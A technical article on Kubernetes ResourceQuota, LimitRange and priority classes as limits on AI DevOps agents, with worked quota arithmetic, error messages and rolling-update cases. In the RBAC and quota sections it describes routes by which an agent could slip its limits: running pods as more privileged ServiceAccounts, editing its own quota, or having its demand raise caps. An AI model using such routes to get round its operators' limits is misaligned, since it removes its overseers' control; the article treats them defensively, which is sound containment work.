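# Kubernetes ResourceQuota, LimitRange and priority classes as limits on AI agents with cluster access

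## How a Kubernetes cluster handles an agent's request

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs software across a group of machines, called a cluster. Each machine is a node. Users package programs as containers, which hold a program and the files it needs, and describe in text what should be running. Kubernetes then starts the containers, restarts them when they fail and spreads them over the nodes. Some users are now AI systems. A DevOps agent deploys, scales or repairs software by calling tools, and it needs credentials to do this in a cluster. With those credentials it can start workloads, enlarge them and sometimes displace other users' workloads. Three built-in kinds of object, ResourceQuota, LimitRange and PriorityClass, limit these actions. They were not designed with agents in mind, and they apply to agents in the same way as to people and scripts.

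The smallest unit that Kubernetes runs is a pod, one or more containers placed together on one node. Pods live in namespaces, named divisions of the cluster to which an administrator can attach permissions and quotas. Nodes, PriorityClasses and namespaces themselves are cluster-scoped, meaning they belong to no namespace. People usually create pods through a Deployment, an object that specifies a number of identical pods (replicas). The control plane is the set of components that store these objects and act on them. One of these components, the API server, receives every request.

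Take an agent that works only in the namespace agent-dev. The administrator has set a quota there: the pods may together request 8 CPUs and 16Gi of memory, their limits may add up to 16 CPUs and 32Gi, and there may be at most 20 pods. (Gi and Mi stand for gibibytes and mebibytes; 1Gi is 1,024Mi.) A developer asks the agent for a small web service in three copies, and the agent writes a manifest, the text that declares the object it wants:

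```yaml
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: web
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  replicas: 3
  selector:
    matchLabels: {app: web}
  template:
    metadata:
      labels: {app: web}
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: web
        image: registry.example/web:v1
        resources:
          requests: {cpu: 250m, memory: 64Mi}
          limits: {cpu: 500m, memory: 128Mi}
```

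The part under "template" describes a single pod, and "replicas: 3" asks for three of them.

### From the token to a stored Deployment

The agent sends the manifest to the API server over an encrypted connection, and the API server first checks the sender's identity. An agent normally identifies itself as a ServiceAccount, a non-human account that belongs to a namespace, and attaches a signed token to each request. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, the API server checks the token's signature, whether it has expired, whether the objects it refers to are still valid, whether the token itself is currently valid, and whether its stated audience is correct. If authentication fails, the API server returns HTTP status 401.

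Since v1.22, Kubernetes has given a pod a short-lived token that it rotates automatically and invalidates as soon as the pod is deleted. Deleting the pod is therefore a convenient way to revoke the access of an agent that runs inside the cluster. An agent that runs elsewhere can also obtain short-lived tokens, but its operator may be tempted to store a permanent one. The Kubernetes project advises against this because anyone who obtains a permanent token can keep using it.

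The API server then authorizes the request, usually through role-based access control (RBAC). As Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains, a Role lists verbs (get, list, create, update, patch, delete) and the kinds of object they apply to, and a RoleBinding grants that Role to an account within one namespace. The agent here might have a Role that lets it read pods and their logs, and read, create, update and patch Deployments. RBAC has no "deny" rules, so an agent's permissions are the union of everything bound to its account. If no rule allows the request, the API server returns a 403 error.

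Two of the ready-made roles deserve care with agents:

- "cluster-admin", even when an administrator binds it to a single namespace, gives full control over every object there, and so over the quota. The "admin" role lacks write access to quotas.
- "edit" lets its holder run pods as any ServiceAccount in the namespace and so gain that account's access. The remedy is to write a narrower Role and to keep accounts with wider powers out of agent-dev altogether.

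An authorized request then reaches admission, where the API server may change or reject it before storing anything. Requests that only read data skip this stage. Admission controllers are small modules inside the API server that, unlike authorization modules, can read the contents of the object. Mutating controllers run first and may change the object, then validating controllers accept or reject it. According to the Kubernetes guide to API access, a request can proceed if any one authorization module approves it, but any one admission controller can still reject it.

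ResourceQuota, one of the validating controllers, checks almost nothing on this Deployment. CPU and memory count against the quota when a pod is created, and the Deployment is so far only a request for pods. An administrator can also cap the number of Deployments, but the quota in agent-dev doesn't. The API server runs its standard validation for Deployments, writes the object to its store and reports success to the agent before any container is running.

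### From the Deployment to running containers

Controllers then take over. These control plane programs compare what users have declared with what exists, and act on the difference. EKS Workshop's *workload management* gives the chain as Deployment, ReplicaSet, pods. The Deployment produces a ReplicaSet, an object whose only purpose is to keep a given number of replicas running, and the ReplicaSet's controller requests three pods from the API server. Each request goes through authentication, authorization and admission again, but the controller sends it under its own account and permissions, so the agent's Role no longer applies.

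At this second pass the three controls come into play, and in v1.36 the API server enables the admission controllers behind them by default:

- A LimitRange sets default, minimum and maximum sizes for single containers, pods or storage claims in a namespace; it acts in both phases of admission, filling in missing figures and then checking the result.
- A PriorityClass gives pods a rank; admission copies the rank into the pod as a number (and rejects a pod that names a class which doesn't exist), and the scheduler uses it later, when it may remove lower-ranked pods to make room.
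- A ResourceQuota caps the total resources or the number of objects in a namespace; it acts in the validating phase and refuses any pod that would take the total over the cap.

The quota controller raises the namespace's usage figure while it admits a pod, although another controller may still reject the pod. The figure can therefore be briefly wrong, and the Kubernetes documentation on admission uses this as its standard example of a side effect that needs later reconciliation.

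Because of the double pass, creating a Deployment succeeds even when the namespace has no room for all its pods, as Kubernetes' *Policies* points out. An agent that looks only at the reply to its request will conclude that the job is done. It has to read the Deployment's status afterwards to find out how many pods exist, and its Role has to permit that.

The three pods of the web service fit easily, and the API server stores them. The scheduler, another part of the control plane, then uses the requests in the manifest to choose a node for each pod. A request is the amount of a resource that Kubernetes reserves for a container when placing it, in this case 250m (250 thousandths of a CPU) and 64Mi of memory. The scheduler puts a pod on a node only if the requests of all the pods there, including the new one, fit within the node's capacity. It ignores actual usage, so a node is full once its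 pods have requested all its capacity, even if they use almost none of it. A pod that fits on no node stays pending.

The limit is the most that the container may use, in this case 500m of CPU and 128Mi of memory. The kubelet, the program that manages containers on each node, applies it through the operating system's kernel. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, the kernel enforces the CPU and memory limits differently. It makes a container that reaches half a CPU wait, so the web server slows down but keeps running. A container that goes over 128Mi of memory may keep running for a while, but the kernel may then kill one of its processes. A container using 100Mi is within its limit but above its request, and if the node runs short of memory, Kubernetes is likely to evict its pod.

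A person or model writing a manifest can accidentally request the wrong amount of CPU or memory. If the manifest sets a limit but no request, and no default applies, Kubernetes copies the limit into the request, so the pod may reserve more than its author meant. The suffix "m" means thousandths for memory as well as CPU, so "400m" of memory requests 0.4 bytes.

Kubernetes is also changing how it enforces memory limits. A feature that slows a container's memory use before it reaches the limit was listed as alpha in the v1.36 documentation. Kubernetes moved it to beta and turned it on by default in v1.37, released on 26 August, with settings meant to avoid unexpectedly throttling existing workloads (Kubernetes, 2026). The Kubernetes release calendar lists v1.38 for 16 December 2026, so operators should check the status of such features in the version their cluster runs.

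### What RBAC leaves open

RBAC determines whether the agent may create a Deployment in agent-dev, but it can't limit the number or size of the Deployment's replicas. Those values are fields inside the object, and RBAC checks only the sender, the verb, and the object's kind, name and namespace. A Role that allows a Deployment with three replicas at a quarter of a CPU each also allows one with three hundred replicas at sixteen CPUs each. Restricting the Role to objects with particular names doesn't help with creation either, because a new object's name may not be available when the API server authorizes the request.

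An administrator can only partly prevent an agent from increasing pods' CPU and memory by withholding permissions. Since v1.35, a client can change the CPU and memory of a running pod in place through a subresource. A Role has to list that subresource separately, so an administrator can leave it out. But an agent that is allowed to edit the Deployment can raise the figures in the template, and the controller will then replace the old pods with bigger ones. Removing the right to edit Deployments would close that route, but a deployment agent needs that right to do its job.

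In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) makes the same complaint about scaling down, since RBAC cannot allow an agent to scale a workload while forbidding it to scale the workload to zero. He proposes a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, a rule inside the API server that checks a request's content or sender. The paper offers a design and reports no measurements, but the claim about RBAC needs none because it follows from what an RBAC rule can contain.

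A rule that matches only the agent's account applies to the Deployment, which the agent submits, but not to the pods, which the controller submits. The quota and the LimitRange cover those pods too, because they apply to any pod created in the namespace, regardless of which account sent the request.

### How agents reach clusters in 2026

In the simplest arrangement, the agent has a command line and runs kubectl, the standard Kubernetes client, with a token for its own ServiceAccount. Its requests take exactly the path described above.

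A second arrangement puts a tool server between the agent and the cluster. The agent calls tools, commonly over the Model Context Protocol (a standard by which agents discover and call tools), and the server turns each call into a request to the cluster. In the architecture that Podala Narasimha proposes, the agent's pod has no network route to the API server, and the tool servers hold the credentials. RBAC applies to the tool server's account unless the server passes on the identity of the user behind the request. The paper recommends passing it on so that no user can use the agent's wider permissions.

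The agent can also work without write access to the cluster. It proposes a change to a repository of manifests, a person reviews it, and a program such as Argo CD applies whatever the repository contains. This practice, known as GitOps, keeps a history of changes and makes them easy to revert. Because the request to the cluster comes from Argo CD's account, control over the agent's changes depends less on the agent's Role than on who may merge them. If a reviewer approves a replica count that looks harmless, the quota in agent-dev still counts the pods against its limit.

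How much the agent may do by itself is a separate choice from the route it takes, and recent examples cover most of the range. In June 2026 the CNCF (the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the Kubernetes project) published a walkthrough of a read-only agent. It runs a small local model inside the cluster, and its ServiceAccount has only the verbs "get" and "list", on pods, logs, events, Deployments and a few other kinds of object. Its prompts and RBAC rules are stored in Git, and Argo CD applies them. The agent cannot start a pod, but an engineer may act on a bad diagnosis, so the walkthrough somewhat overstates the agent's safety when it argues that its mistakes have no consequences.

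New Relic's Kubernetes agent is in public preview and scheduled for demonstration at the KubeCon conference of 9 to 12 November 2026. According to the trade outlet DQ Channels, which relays the company's own description, the agent runs more than 90 diagnostic detectors and writes code to fix the problems it finds, and engineers review and execute that code. How well this review protects the cluster depends on how carefully the engineer reads the code, and a missing memory limit is easy to overlook in an otherwise sensible fix.

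Some agents can change the cluster as well as read from it. *KubeIntellect* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, 2025) describes a system that turns plain-language requests into operations across the whole Kubernetes API, including deletion, scaling and running commands inside containers. When no existing tool fits a request, the system generates one. The paper reports that 93% of its attempts to generate a tool succeeded and that it handled 200 test queries with complete reliability. These figures measure whether the system does what users ask, not whether anything stops it when a request is a mistake. The system asks the user for clarification or approval when its model detects ambiguity, and it refuses privileged actions to users with read-only profiles, but a language model takes part in that screening, whereas Kubernetes enforces a quota without one.

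Operators can change an agent's level of access over time. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes a four-phase progression from shadow mode to autonomous operation, and the CNCF walkthrough recommends starting every agent read-only and adding one verb at a time, each with its own review. Both are sound ways to decide when an agent gets the "create" verb. Once it has that verb, the number and size of the pods it can create depend on the limits in the namespace.

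## An agent asks for fifty replicas: the namespace quota

Suppose that agent-dev holds a single Deployment called worker, which takes jobs from a queue and has two replicas. The queue has grown long and a developer asks the agent to clear it. The agent changes "replicas: 2" to "replicas: 50" and submits the manifest again. Each worker pod has one container with these figures:

```yaml
resources:
  requests: {cpu: 500m, memory: 1Gi}
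  limits: {cpu: "1", memory: 2Gi}
```

Fifty such pods would reserve 25 CPUs and 50Gi of memory, about three times what the administrator has allowed in this ResourceQuota:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: agent-quota
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  hard:
    requests.cpu: "8"
    requests.memory: 16Gi
    limits.cpu: "16"
    limits.memory: 32Gi
    pods: "20"
```

Kubernetes runs 16 of the pods and refuses to create the other 34.

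### How many pods fit

Each line under "hard" is a separate cap, and a new pod has to fit under all of them. Dividing each cap by what one worker pod declares gives the number of pods which that line allows:

| Quota line | Cap | One worker pod | Pods that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| requests.cpu | 8 CPUs | 0.5 CPU | 16 |
| requests.memory | 16Gi | 1Gi | 16 |
| limits.cpu | 16 CPUs | 1 CPU | 16 |
| limits.memory | 32Gi | 2Gi | 16 |
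| pods | 20 | 1 | 20 |

The smallest result decides. If $Q_r$ is the cap on line $r$, $U_r$ the amount that other pods in the namespace already use, and $p_r$ the amount that one new pod adds, then the number of pods that fit is

$$N = \min_r \left\lfloor \frac{Q_r - U_r}{p_r} \right\rfloor$$

with each division rounded down. Here $U_r$ is zero on every line. If the three-pod web service from the earlier example were still running, it would take 0.75 CPU of the requests and 1.5 CPUs of the limits. Both CPU lines would then come to 14.5, so 14 workers would fit.

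The four compute lines allow the same number of workers only because the worker's requests and limits happen to be in the same proportions as the quota's. The web service's pods are smaller, so the CPU lines would allow 32 of them and the memory lines 256, but the pod line would cap them at 20. The Kubernetes documentation recommends a cap on pods because a user who creates many small ones can exhaust the cluster's supply of pod IP addresses.

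An agent might try to fit more workers by halving their requests. The request lines would then allow 32 pods, but the limit lines would still allow only 16, so the agent would have to lower the limits too. The limit lines were added later. The original Kubernetes design document, *Admission control plugin*, counted only requests against the quota. In its example, three pods under a quota of 4 CPUs request 1, 2 and 1 but have limits of 4, 2 and 3, so together they could use 9. In agent-dev, the limit lines cap total use at 16 CPUs and 32Gi of memory, because the kernel enforces each container's limit and the quota caps the sum of those limits.

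### How the API server keeps the total

A ResourceQuota has a second part, its status, which Kubernetes fills in. It contains the caps in force ("hard") and the running totals ("used"). When the ReplicaSet's controller asks for the sixteenth worker pod, the totals stand at 7.5 CPUs and 15Gi of requests. The admission controller adds the new pod's figures, arrives exactly at the caps, writes the new totals into the status and lets the pod through. The seventeenth pod would bring the CPU requests to 8.5, so the API server answers with status 403 and a message of this form:

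```text
pods "worker-7c9d5-x2k4p" is forbidden: exceeded quota: agent-quota,
requested: limits.cpu=1,limits.memory=2Gi,requests.cpu=500m,requests.memory=1Gi,
used: limits.cpu=16,limits.memory=32Gi,requests.cpu=8,requests.memory=16Gi,
limited: limits.cpu=16,limits.memory=32Gi,requests.cpu=8,requests.memory=16Gi
```

The message lists only the lines that the pod would break, which is why "pods" is missing from it.

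Many pod requests can arrive at the same moment, and a simple read followed by a write would let them overspend. The design document prevents this with an atomic compare-and-swap, a write that succeeds only if nobody has changed the record since the writer read it. Every stored object carries a version that changes with each write. Say that 15 workers exist and two more pod requests arrive together:

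1. Both checks read the quota at version 41, with 7.5 CPUs used, and both find that one more pod fits.
2. The first check writes "8 used" on the condition that the version is still 41. The write succeeds and the version changes to 42.
3. The second check attempts the same conditional write, which fails because the version is no longer 41.
4. The second check has to start from the new figures, finds 8 CPUs used and refuses its pod.

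Every pod created in the namespace therefore has to update one record, which the design document describes as a deliberate bottleneck. It recommends keeping all of a namespace's caps in one quota object to reduce the slowdown. The documentation for a newer version of Kubernetes' *resourcequota* package describes an evaluator that processes related requests in chunks where possible.

Admission can safely add to the total but not subtract from it, because a request to delete a pod may pass admission and still fail afterwards, which would leave the total too low. The quota controller, a separate program in the control plane, lowers the total instead. In an older release of its source code, Kubernetes' *resource_quota_controller.go* (2014), the controller responds when a deletion or another relevant change frees part of a quota. It recalculates the whole quota's usage from the objects that exist,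 rather than subtracting the pod's figures, and writes the result if it differs from the recorded one. It also does this for every quota at a regular interval.

The controller also copies the caps that an administrator sets in a quota's spec into its status. Admission compares new pods with the caps in the status, so a change takes effect only after the controller has copied it. It puts quotas with uncopied changes into a priority queue.

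Recalculation also corrects the total when the API server counts a pod against the quota and then rejects it. In Red Hat Bugzilla's *Quota usage increases when request>limit and return to the original status* (2016), a tester reported that an invalid pod, whose request exceeded its limit, raised the recorded usage for about five minutes. Overcounting can delay a legitimate pod but can't let an agent exceed its quota.

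#### Pending pods count in full

*Deferred ResourceQuota Validation and Usage Tracking* (Chekrygin, 2025) reproduces the function that determines which pods count toward a quota. The function excludes pods that have succeeded or failed. It also excludes pods that are still shutting down after their grace period has expired, as happens when a node is lost, because counting them could prevent a user from starting replacements. All other pods count, including those the scheduler has not placed on a node. In Chekrygin's example, two pods use up a quota of 2 CPUs although neither is running, because one fits no node and the other is held by a scheduling gate. The API server then refuses a third pod that could have run.

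An agent can easily do this to itself. If it writes a node requirement that no machine meets, 16 pending workers fill the quota, and a corrected Deployment under another name gets no pods until the agent removes the original Deployment.

Chekrygin proposes checking CPU and memory when the scheduler places a pod, and counting only placed pods against the quota. The cap on the number of pods would still be enforced at admission. With the fifty workers, the API server would store 20 pods and refuse 30. The scheduler would place 16 of the 20, and the other 4 would wait with the reason written in their status, which would be easier to diagnose. But Chekrygin concedes that the scheduler could place too many pods before the usage figure catches up, and suggests a cache that overestimates usage to make this less likely. The current check is better for limiting an agent because it enforces the total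 before the pod exists. The v1.36 documentation still describes the check at admission.

### What the agent sees

The API server accepts the Deployment, as it did the web service, and its reply mentions no quota. If the agent asks for the Deployment a minute later, it gets:

```text
NAME     READY   UP-TO-DATE   AVAILABLE
worker   16/50   16           16
```

The list of pods is even more misleading because it shows 16 healthy pods and no failures. *Deploy blocked*, a training exercise from iximiuz Labs, sets up the same situation with five replicas and room for two. The three missing pods can't show an error because they never existed. The error appears on the ReplicaSet as a FailedCreate event. In a walkthrough in Kubernetes' *Configure Default Memory Requests and Limits for a Namespace*, where a Deployment requests three replicas under a cap of two pods, the quota message also appears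 in the Deployment's full status. The short listing above omits that message, so the agent has to request the complete object to see it.

The Role sketched earlier lets the agent read pods, logs and Deployments, including the Deployment's full status, but not ReplicaSets, events or the quota itself. Adding "get" and "list" for those three kinds lets the agent see why its pods are missing and how much of the quota is left, without letting it change anything.

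An agent that stops at the first reply will report 50 running workers. One that notices the shortfall but not its cause may retry, but resubmitting the same manifest changes nothing, and the ReplicaSet's controller is already retrying. A second Deployment with a new name would get no pods either. Deleting the Deployment and creating it again is worse, because it stops 16 running workers.

An agent that creates pods directly receives the 403 itself and may mistake it for an RBAC refusal, which has the same code. The message for a quota refusal contains the words "exceeded quota". After a quota refusal, a retry may succeed as soon as another pod finishes, but an RBAC refusal lasts until someone changes the rules.

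The exercise from iximiuz Labs offers two repairs, shrinking the workload or raising the quota, and includes a command for the second. That is reasonable advice for an administrator, but an agent with permission to run the command effectively has no quota, and a request to "fix the stuck Deployment" would be reason enough to run it. The Kubernetes documentation recommends restricting who may update or delete a quota, for example with a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. In agent-dev, it is enough that no Role bound to the agent's account includes a verb that changes quotas.

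#### The 34 missing pods remain on order

The ReplicaSet's controller keeps trying to create the missing pods as long as the manifest specifies 50 replicas. In the training exercise, they appear within seconds of a quota increase. If an administrator doubles the quota of agent-dev to make room for a new service, 16 more workers may use up the entire increase.

The same thing can happen without any change to the quota. In the namespace with the web service's three pods and 14 workers, a quarter of a CPU remains free in requests and half a CPU in limits, which is too little for another worker. If an eviction then removes one web pod, the free amounts rise to half a CPU and one CPU, exactly enough for a fifteenth worker. If the workers' controller creates that worker before the web service's controller creates a replacement pod, the quota is full and the API server refuses the replacement.

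The agent can prevent this by lowering the replica count to the number that fits, once it knows that number. An administrator can also give important services their own namespace and quota. To detect the problem, iximiuz Labs suggests alerts on FailedCreate events and on quotas more than about 80% used.

### Updating a Deployment that fills the quota

Suppose the agent sets the worker Deployment to 16 replicas in an otherwise empty namespace, which exactly fills the quota. The next day a developer asks for a new version of the worker. According to Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime*, any change to the Deployment's pod template starts a rolling update, which gradually replaces the old pods with new ones. Two settings control its pace. "maxUnavailable" limits how many pods may be missing during the update, and "maxSurge" limits how many extra pods may exist. Both default to 25%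 of the replica count, which is four here. If the quota had room, the update would run up to 20 pods at once and keep at least 12 available.

No extra pod can start in the full namespace because all four compute lines are at their caps, although the pod line would permit four more. The update still proceeds because Kubernetes is allowed to remove four old pods first. Once they are gone and the quota controller has recalculated usage, the next attempts to create new pods succeed. When those pods are ready, Kubernetes removes more of the old ones. It replaces the workers in batches of up to four, and capacity drops by a quarter during the update. The new ReplicaSet may record FailedCreate events, which an agent shouldn't mistake for a failed update.

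Now suppose that the manifest sets "maxUnavailable: 0", a sensible choice for a service that must keep its full capacity. According to an older edition of the Kubernetes documentation, a Deployment does not kill old pods until enough new ones have come up. No new pod can come up because the old ones occupy the whole quota, so the update stalls. After 600 seconds without progress, the default deadline, Kubernetes sets the Deployment's "Progressing" condition to False. The 16 old pods continue to run the old version, so an agent that checks only whether the pods are healthy will miss the stalled update. "kubectl rollout status" is the better check because it follows the update itself.

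Kubernetes rounds maxUnavailable down and maxSurge up when it converts percentages to pod counts. For a Deployment of three replicas, the default 25% is 0.75, which gives zero unavailable pods and one extra pod. A rolling update of a small Deployment with default settings therefore stalls in a full namespace, just as if someone had set maxUnavailable to 0.

The other case is the Deployment that the agent left at 50 replicas with 16 running. Kubernetes calculates the percentage from the number requested, and a quarter of 50, rounded down, is 12. At least 38 pods therefore have to stay available, but only 16 exist, so Kubernetes can't remove any healthy old pod. It can't create a new one either. The agent has to reduce the replica count to 16 before it can deliver the new version, even if that version contains an urgent fix.

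There are three ways to avoid a stall:

- Allow at least one pod to be unavailable, and accept slightly less capacity during updates.
- Leave room for the extra pods. With default settings, 12 is the largest number of workers that can update in agent-dev without hitting a cap, since 12 plus 3 extra makes 15, while 13 would need 4 extra and come to 17. To update 16 workers with 4 extra, the administrator would have to raise the quota to 10 CPUs and 20Gi in requests, and 20 CPUs and 40Gi in limits.
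- Choose the "Recreate" strategy, which stops all old pods before starting new ones and causes an outage.

An agent can't avoid the quota by enlarging the existing pods in place. According to the Kubernetes walkthrough, the quota applies to a pod's new size, and the pod keeps its old size if the new one would exceed the cap.

### Lowered caps, crowded clusters and idle pods

If an administrator responds to the agent's misbehavior by lowering the quota from 8 CPUs to 4, all 16 workers keep running. According to the Kubernetes documentation, quota changes don't affect existing resources, so the status shows 8 CPUs used out of 4. The lower quota only blocks new pods, and another worker can't start until seven or fewer remain. To reduce the load immediately, the administrator also has to scale down the Deployment or delete it.

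Lowering the cap can also stall an ordinary update partway. With the default settings, Kubernetes would remove four of the 16 old workers. The remaining 12 request 6 CPUs, which is still above the new cap, so no new worker can start and Kubernetes can't remove any more old ones. The Deployment is then stuck on the old version with three quarters of its pods. An administrator who lowers a quota should reduce the replica count at the same time.

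A quota also doesn't guarantee that the capacity exists, because Kubernetes expresses quotas in absolute figures and does not compare them with the size of the cluster. Suppose three agents each have a namespace like agent-dev, with quotas totaling 24 CPUs, on a cluster that can offer 20. If two of the agents fill their quotas, 4 CPUs remain for the third. The API server accepts all 16 of its workers, but the scheduler places only 8, and the other 8 wait. This contention is first come, first served, according to the documentation. In the documentation's own example, the administrator avoids it by giving one team 10 of 16 cores and another team 4, and keeping 2 in reserve. Quotas can also total less than the cluster's capacity, since adding nodes does not raise them.

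The documentation suggests that an operator who wants quotas to follow demand could write a controller that watches usage, adds nodes and raises the caps. If an agent is in the namespace, the controller needs a limit on how far it can raise them. Otherwise the agent's request for 50 replicas would count as demand, and the controller would raise the cap to meet it.

The quota counts the resources that pods declare, not what they use, so sixteen workers waiting at an empty queue fill it as completely as sixteen busy ones. The Kubernetes design document gives two reasons for this: users should pay for the capacity that the scheduler sets aside for them, and actual use fluctuates too much to track. An agent that requests four times what its program needs uses up its allowance four times as fast and reserves node capacity that other namespaces could have used. The quota's "used" figure doesn't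 measure how busy the machines are, so administrators need separate monitoring for that. Lowering the requests in the manifest reduces idle reservations. A quota caps GPUs and storage only if it has separate lines for them.

### Quotas for some of the pods

A quota normally counts every pod in its namespace, but an administrator can add a scope so that it counts only pods with a certain property. Two of these scopes depend on whether a pod has a time limit, which is set in the field "activeDeadlineSeconds". "Terminating" matches pods that set this field, and "NotTerminating" matches the rest. The name "Terminating" is misleading because a pod it matches may have hours left to run.

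This division is useful when an agent both maintains services and runs short tests. The administrator could replace the single quota with two:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: services
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  hard: {requests.cpu: "6", limits.cpu: "12", pods: "14"}
  scopes: [NotTerminating]
---
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: tests
  namespace: agent-dev
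spec:
  hard: {requests.cpu: "2", limits.cpu: "4", pods: "6"}
  scopes: [Terminating]
```

(The memory lines, omitted here, would divide in the same way.) The totals stay at 8 CPUs, 16 CPUs and 20 pods, but a burst of tests can no longer take the services' share, and at most 12 workers without a deadline can run. The two scopes need separate objects because Kubernetes does not allow both in one quota. Both objects are necessary. A pod that matches no quota counts against none, so with "tests" alone the agent could start any number of pods without a deadline. An additional quota without a scope would limit them, since a pod has to satisfy every quota that matches it.

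Another pair of scopes, "BestEffort" and "NotBestEffort", separates pods that declare no CPU or memory requests or limits from those that do. A best-effort quota can cap only the number of pods, because they have no declared amounts to add up. In agent-dev this scope would have no pods to count, because the namespace's quota covers CPU and memory, and the API server therefore rejects pods that have no declared amounts when it checks the quota. A further scope selects pods by their priority class.

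## A manifest without resource figures: default and maximum sizes

A developer asks the agent to put a small cache in front of the web service. The agent writes a correct Deployment with three replicas, each with one container called cache, but leaves out the "resources" block. Kubernetes doesn't require that block, so the API server accepts the Deployment. The controls in the namespace then determine what happens to the pods.

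### The same manifest under different controls

In a namespace with neither a quota nor a LimitRange, all three pods start with no cap on their compute resources, which is the default according to Kubernetes' *Limit Ranges*. The scheduler treats their requests as zero, so it may place them on a node whose capacity other pods have already requested in full. If the cache never discards old entries, it can grow until the node runs short of memory, which also harms other teams' pods on that node. The cache's own pods are early candidates for eviction because any memory they use exceeds their request of zero.

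If agent-dev has its quota but no LimitRange, the API server refuses all three pods, because they declare none of the figures that the quota adds up. Each refusal has status 403 and a message of this form:

```text
pods "cache-6b8f7-q9m2d" is forbidden: failed quota: agent-quota:
must specify limits.cpu for: cache; limits.memory for: cache;
requests.cpu for: cache; requests.memory for: cache
```

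The Deployment stays at 0 of 3 pods until the agent adds the missing resource figures. Waiting doesn't help, even in an empty namespace, whereas when the agent asked for fifty workers, a refused pod could still start once another finished. Whether the quota refuses the pods depends on what it covers. A quota that capped only the number of pods would admit the unbounded containers, and one that capped only requests wouldn't require limits.

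An administrator can supply the missing figures with a LimitRange:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: LimitRange
metadata:
  name: agent-sizes
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  limits:
  - type: Container
    defaultRequest: {cpu: 250m, memory: 512Mi}
    default: {cpu: 500m, memory: 1Gi}
```

In a LimitRange, "default" means the default limit. Admission writes the default requests and limits into each pod before it checks the quota, so the three cache pods start. Together they use 0.75 CPU and 1.5Gi of memory from the quota for requests, and 1.5 CPUs and 3Gi from the quota for limits. The Deployment's template still has no figures, so the agent has to read one of the pods to see which figures its containers received.

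The defaults allow the pods to pass the quota check, but they may not match what the program needs. The web service from the earlier example requests 64Mi of memory per pod. Without its "resources" block, each pod would reserve 512Mi, eight times as much. A program that needs 3Gi would start with a limit of 1Gi, and the kernel might kill it repeatedly. An agent that reads only the manifest and the program's logs could easily mistake this for a bug in the program.

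### What the defaults cost

The quota's CPU request line allows 8 ÷ 0.25 = 32 one-container pods with the default figures, and the other three compute lines also allow 32. The pod line stops the agent at 20 pods, which together use 5 CPUs and 10Gi of memory in requests and 10 CPUs and 20Gi in limits. The agent can still use the remaining compute allowance by making the existing pods bigger.

The LimitRange applies its defaults to each container, so a pod with two containers has total requests of 500m CPU and 1Gi of memory, and total limits of 1 CPU and 2Gi. The quota's compute lines now set the maximum, at 16 pods. With three containers per pod, the maximum falls to 10.

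This can shrink a running service. Suppose the agent has 20 one-container pods in an otherwise empty agent-dev and adds a log forwarder to the template, again without resource figures. The rolling update removes all the old pods, but only 16 of the new ones fit. The service loses a fifth of its replicas because of a container that may need very little. The agent could have avoided this by declaring a small request and limit for the log forwarder.

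Manifests with only some of the figures are harder to predict. Kubernetes works through the cases for memory in its guide to namespace defaults. The same rules give these results in agent-dev, leaving the pod line aside:

| The container declares | Stored request | Stored limit | Pods that the memory lines allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| no memory figures | 512Mi | 1Gi | 32 |
| only a request of 256Mi | 256Mi | 1Gi | 32 |
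| only a limit of 2Gi | 2Gi | 2Gi | 8 |
| only a request of 2Gi | none | none | 0 (refused) |

An agent might set only a memory limit of 2Gi as a precaution, expecting the LimitRange's default request of 512Mi to apply. Kubernetes instead copies the limit into the request, so the pod reserves four times as much memory as it would if the manifest had no resource figures.

### Maximum, minimum and ratio

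A single pod can take up the namespace's whole quota. Suppose a nightly report runs slowly and the agent tries to speed it up by requesting 8 CPUs and 16Gi of memory, with limits of 16 CPUs and 32Gi. If agent-dev is empty, this pod fits the quota exactly, and no other pod with CPU or memory figures can start alongside it. If no node has 8 CPUs free, the pod stays pending and does no work, but still uses up the whole quota.

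The administrator can prevent this by adding sizes to the LimitRange:

```yaml
spec:
  limits:
  - type: Container
    defaultRequest: {cpu: 250m, memory: 512Mi}
    default: {cpu: 500m, memory: 1Gi}
    min: {cpu: 50m, memory: 64Mi}
    max: {cpu: "2", memory: 4Gi}
    maxLimitRequestRatio: {cpu: "4", memory: "4"}
  - type: Pod
    max: {cpu: "4", memory: 8Gi}
```

The API server now rejects the oversized report pod with an error message that includes the violated constraint. The entry for whole pods is necessary because a pod can have many containers. Eight containers in one pod, with limits of 2 CPUs each, would otherwise pass the container check and together use up the quota's 16 CPUs of limits. With the pod entry, it takes at least four pods to use up the quota's limits. The agent can still fill the quota, but no longer through a single wrong figure.

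A minimum catches requests that are too small by mistake. With a minimum of 64Mi, the API server refuses a memory request of "400m", which means 0.4 bytes. The minimum also stops an agent from fitting its pods onto a crowded node by requesting almost nothing.

The ratio is the limit divided by the request, and a high one lets pods use far more than the scheduler has reserved for them. Suppose the agent gives each container a request of 50m and a limit of 2 CPUs, a ratio of 40. The quota on CPU limits allows eight such pods, which together reserve only 0.4 CPU. The scheduler could place all eight on one node with half a CPU unreserved, where they could try to use 16. With a maximum ratio of 4, each pod has to request at least 500m, so the eight reserve at least 4 CPUs. An administrator has more reason to keep the ratio low for memory than for CPU, because a memory shortage can get processes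 killed rather than just slow them down.

The quota is still necessary because a LimitRange checks one pod at a time. Without the quota, the agent could start any number of pods of the permitted size.

### When a default contradicts the manifest

Kubernetes applies default sizes without checking them against the figures already in a manifest. In the documentation's example, a LimitRange sets the default CPU request and limit to 500m and allows sizes from 100m to 1 CPU. A pod requests 700m, which is within that range, but declares no limit. Admission adds the default limit of 500m, so the pod requests more than it may use. The API server rejects it with the message that the request "must be less than or equal to cpu limit". The documentation describes the pod as one that won't be scheduled, but it never reaches the scheduler.

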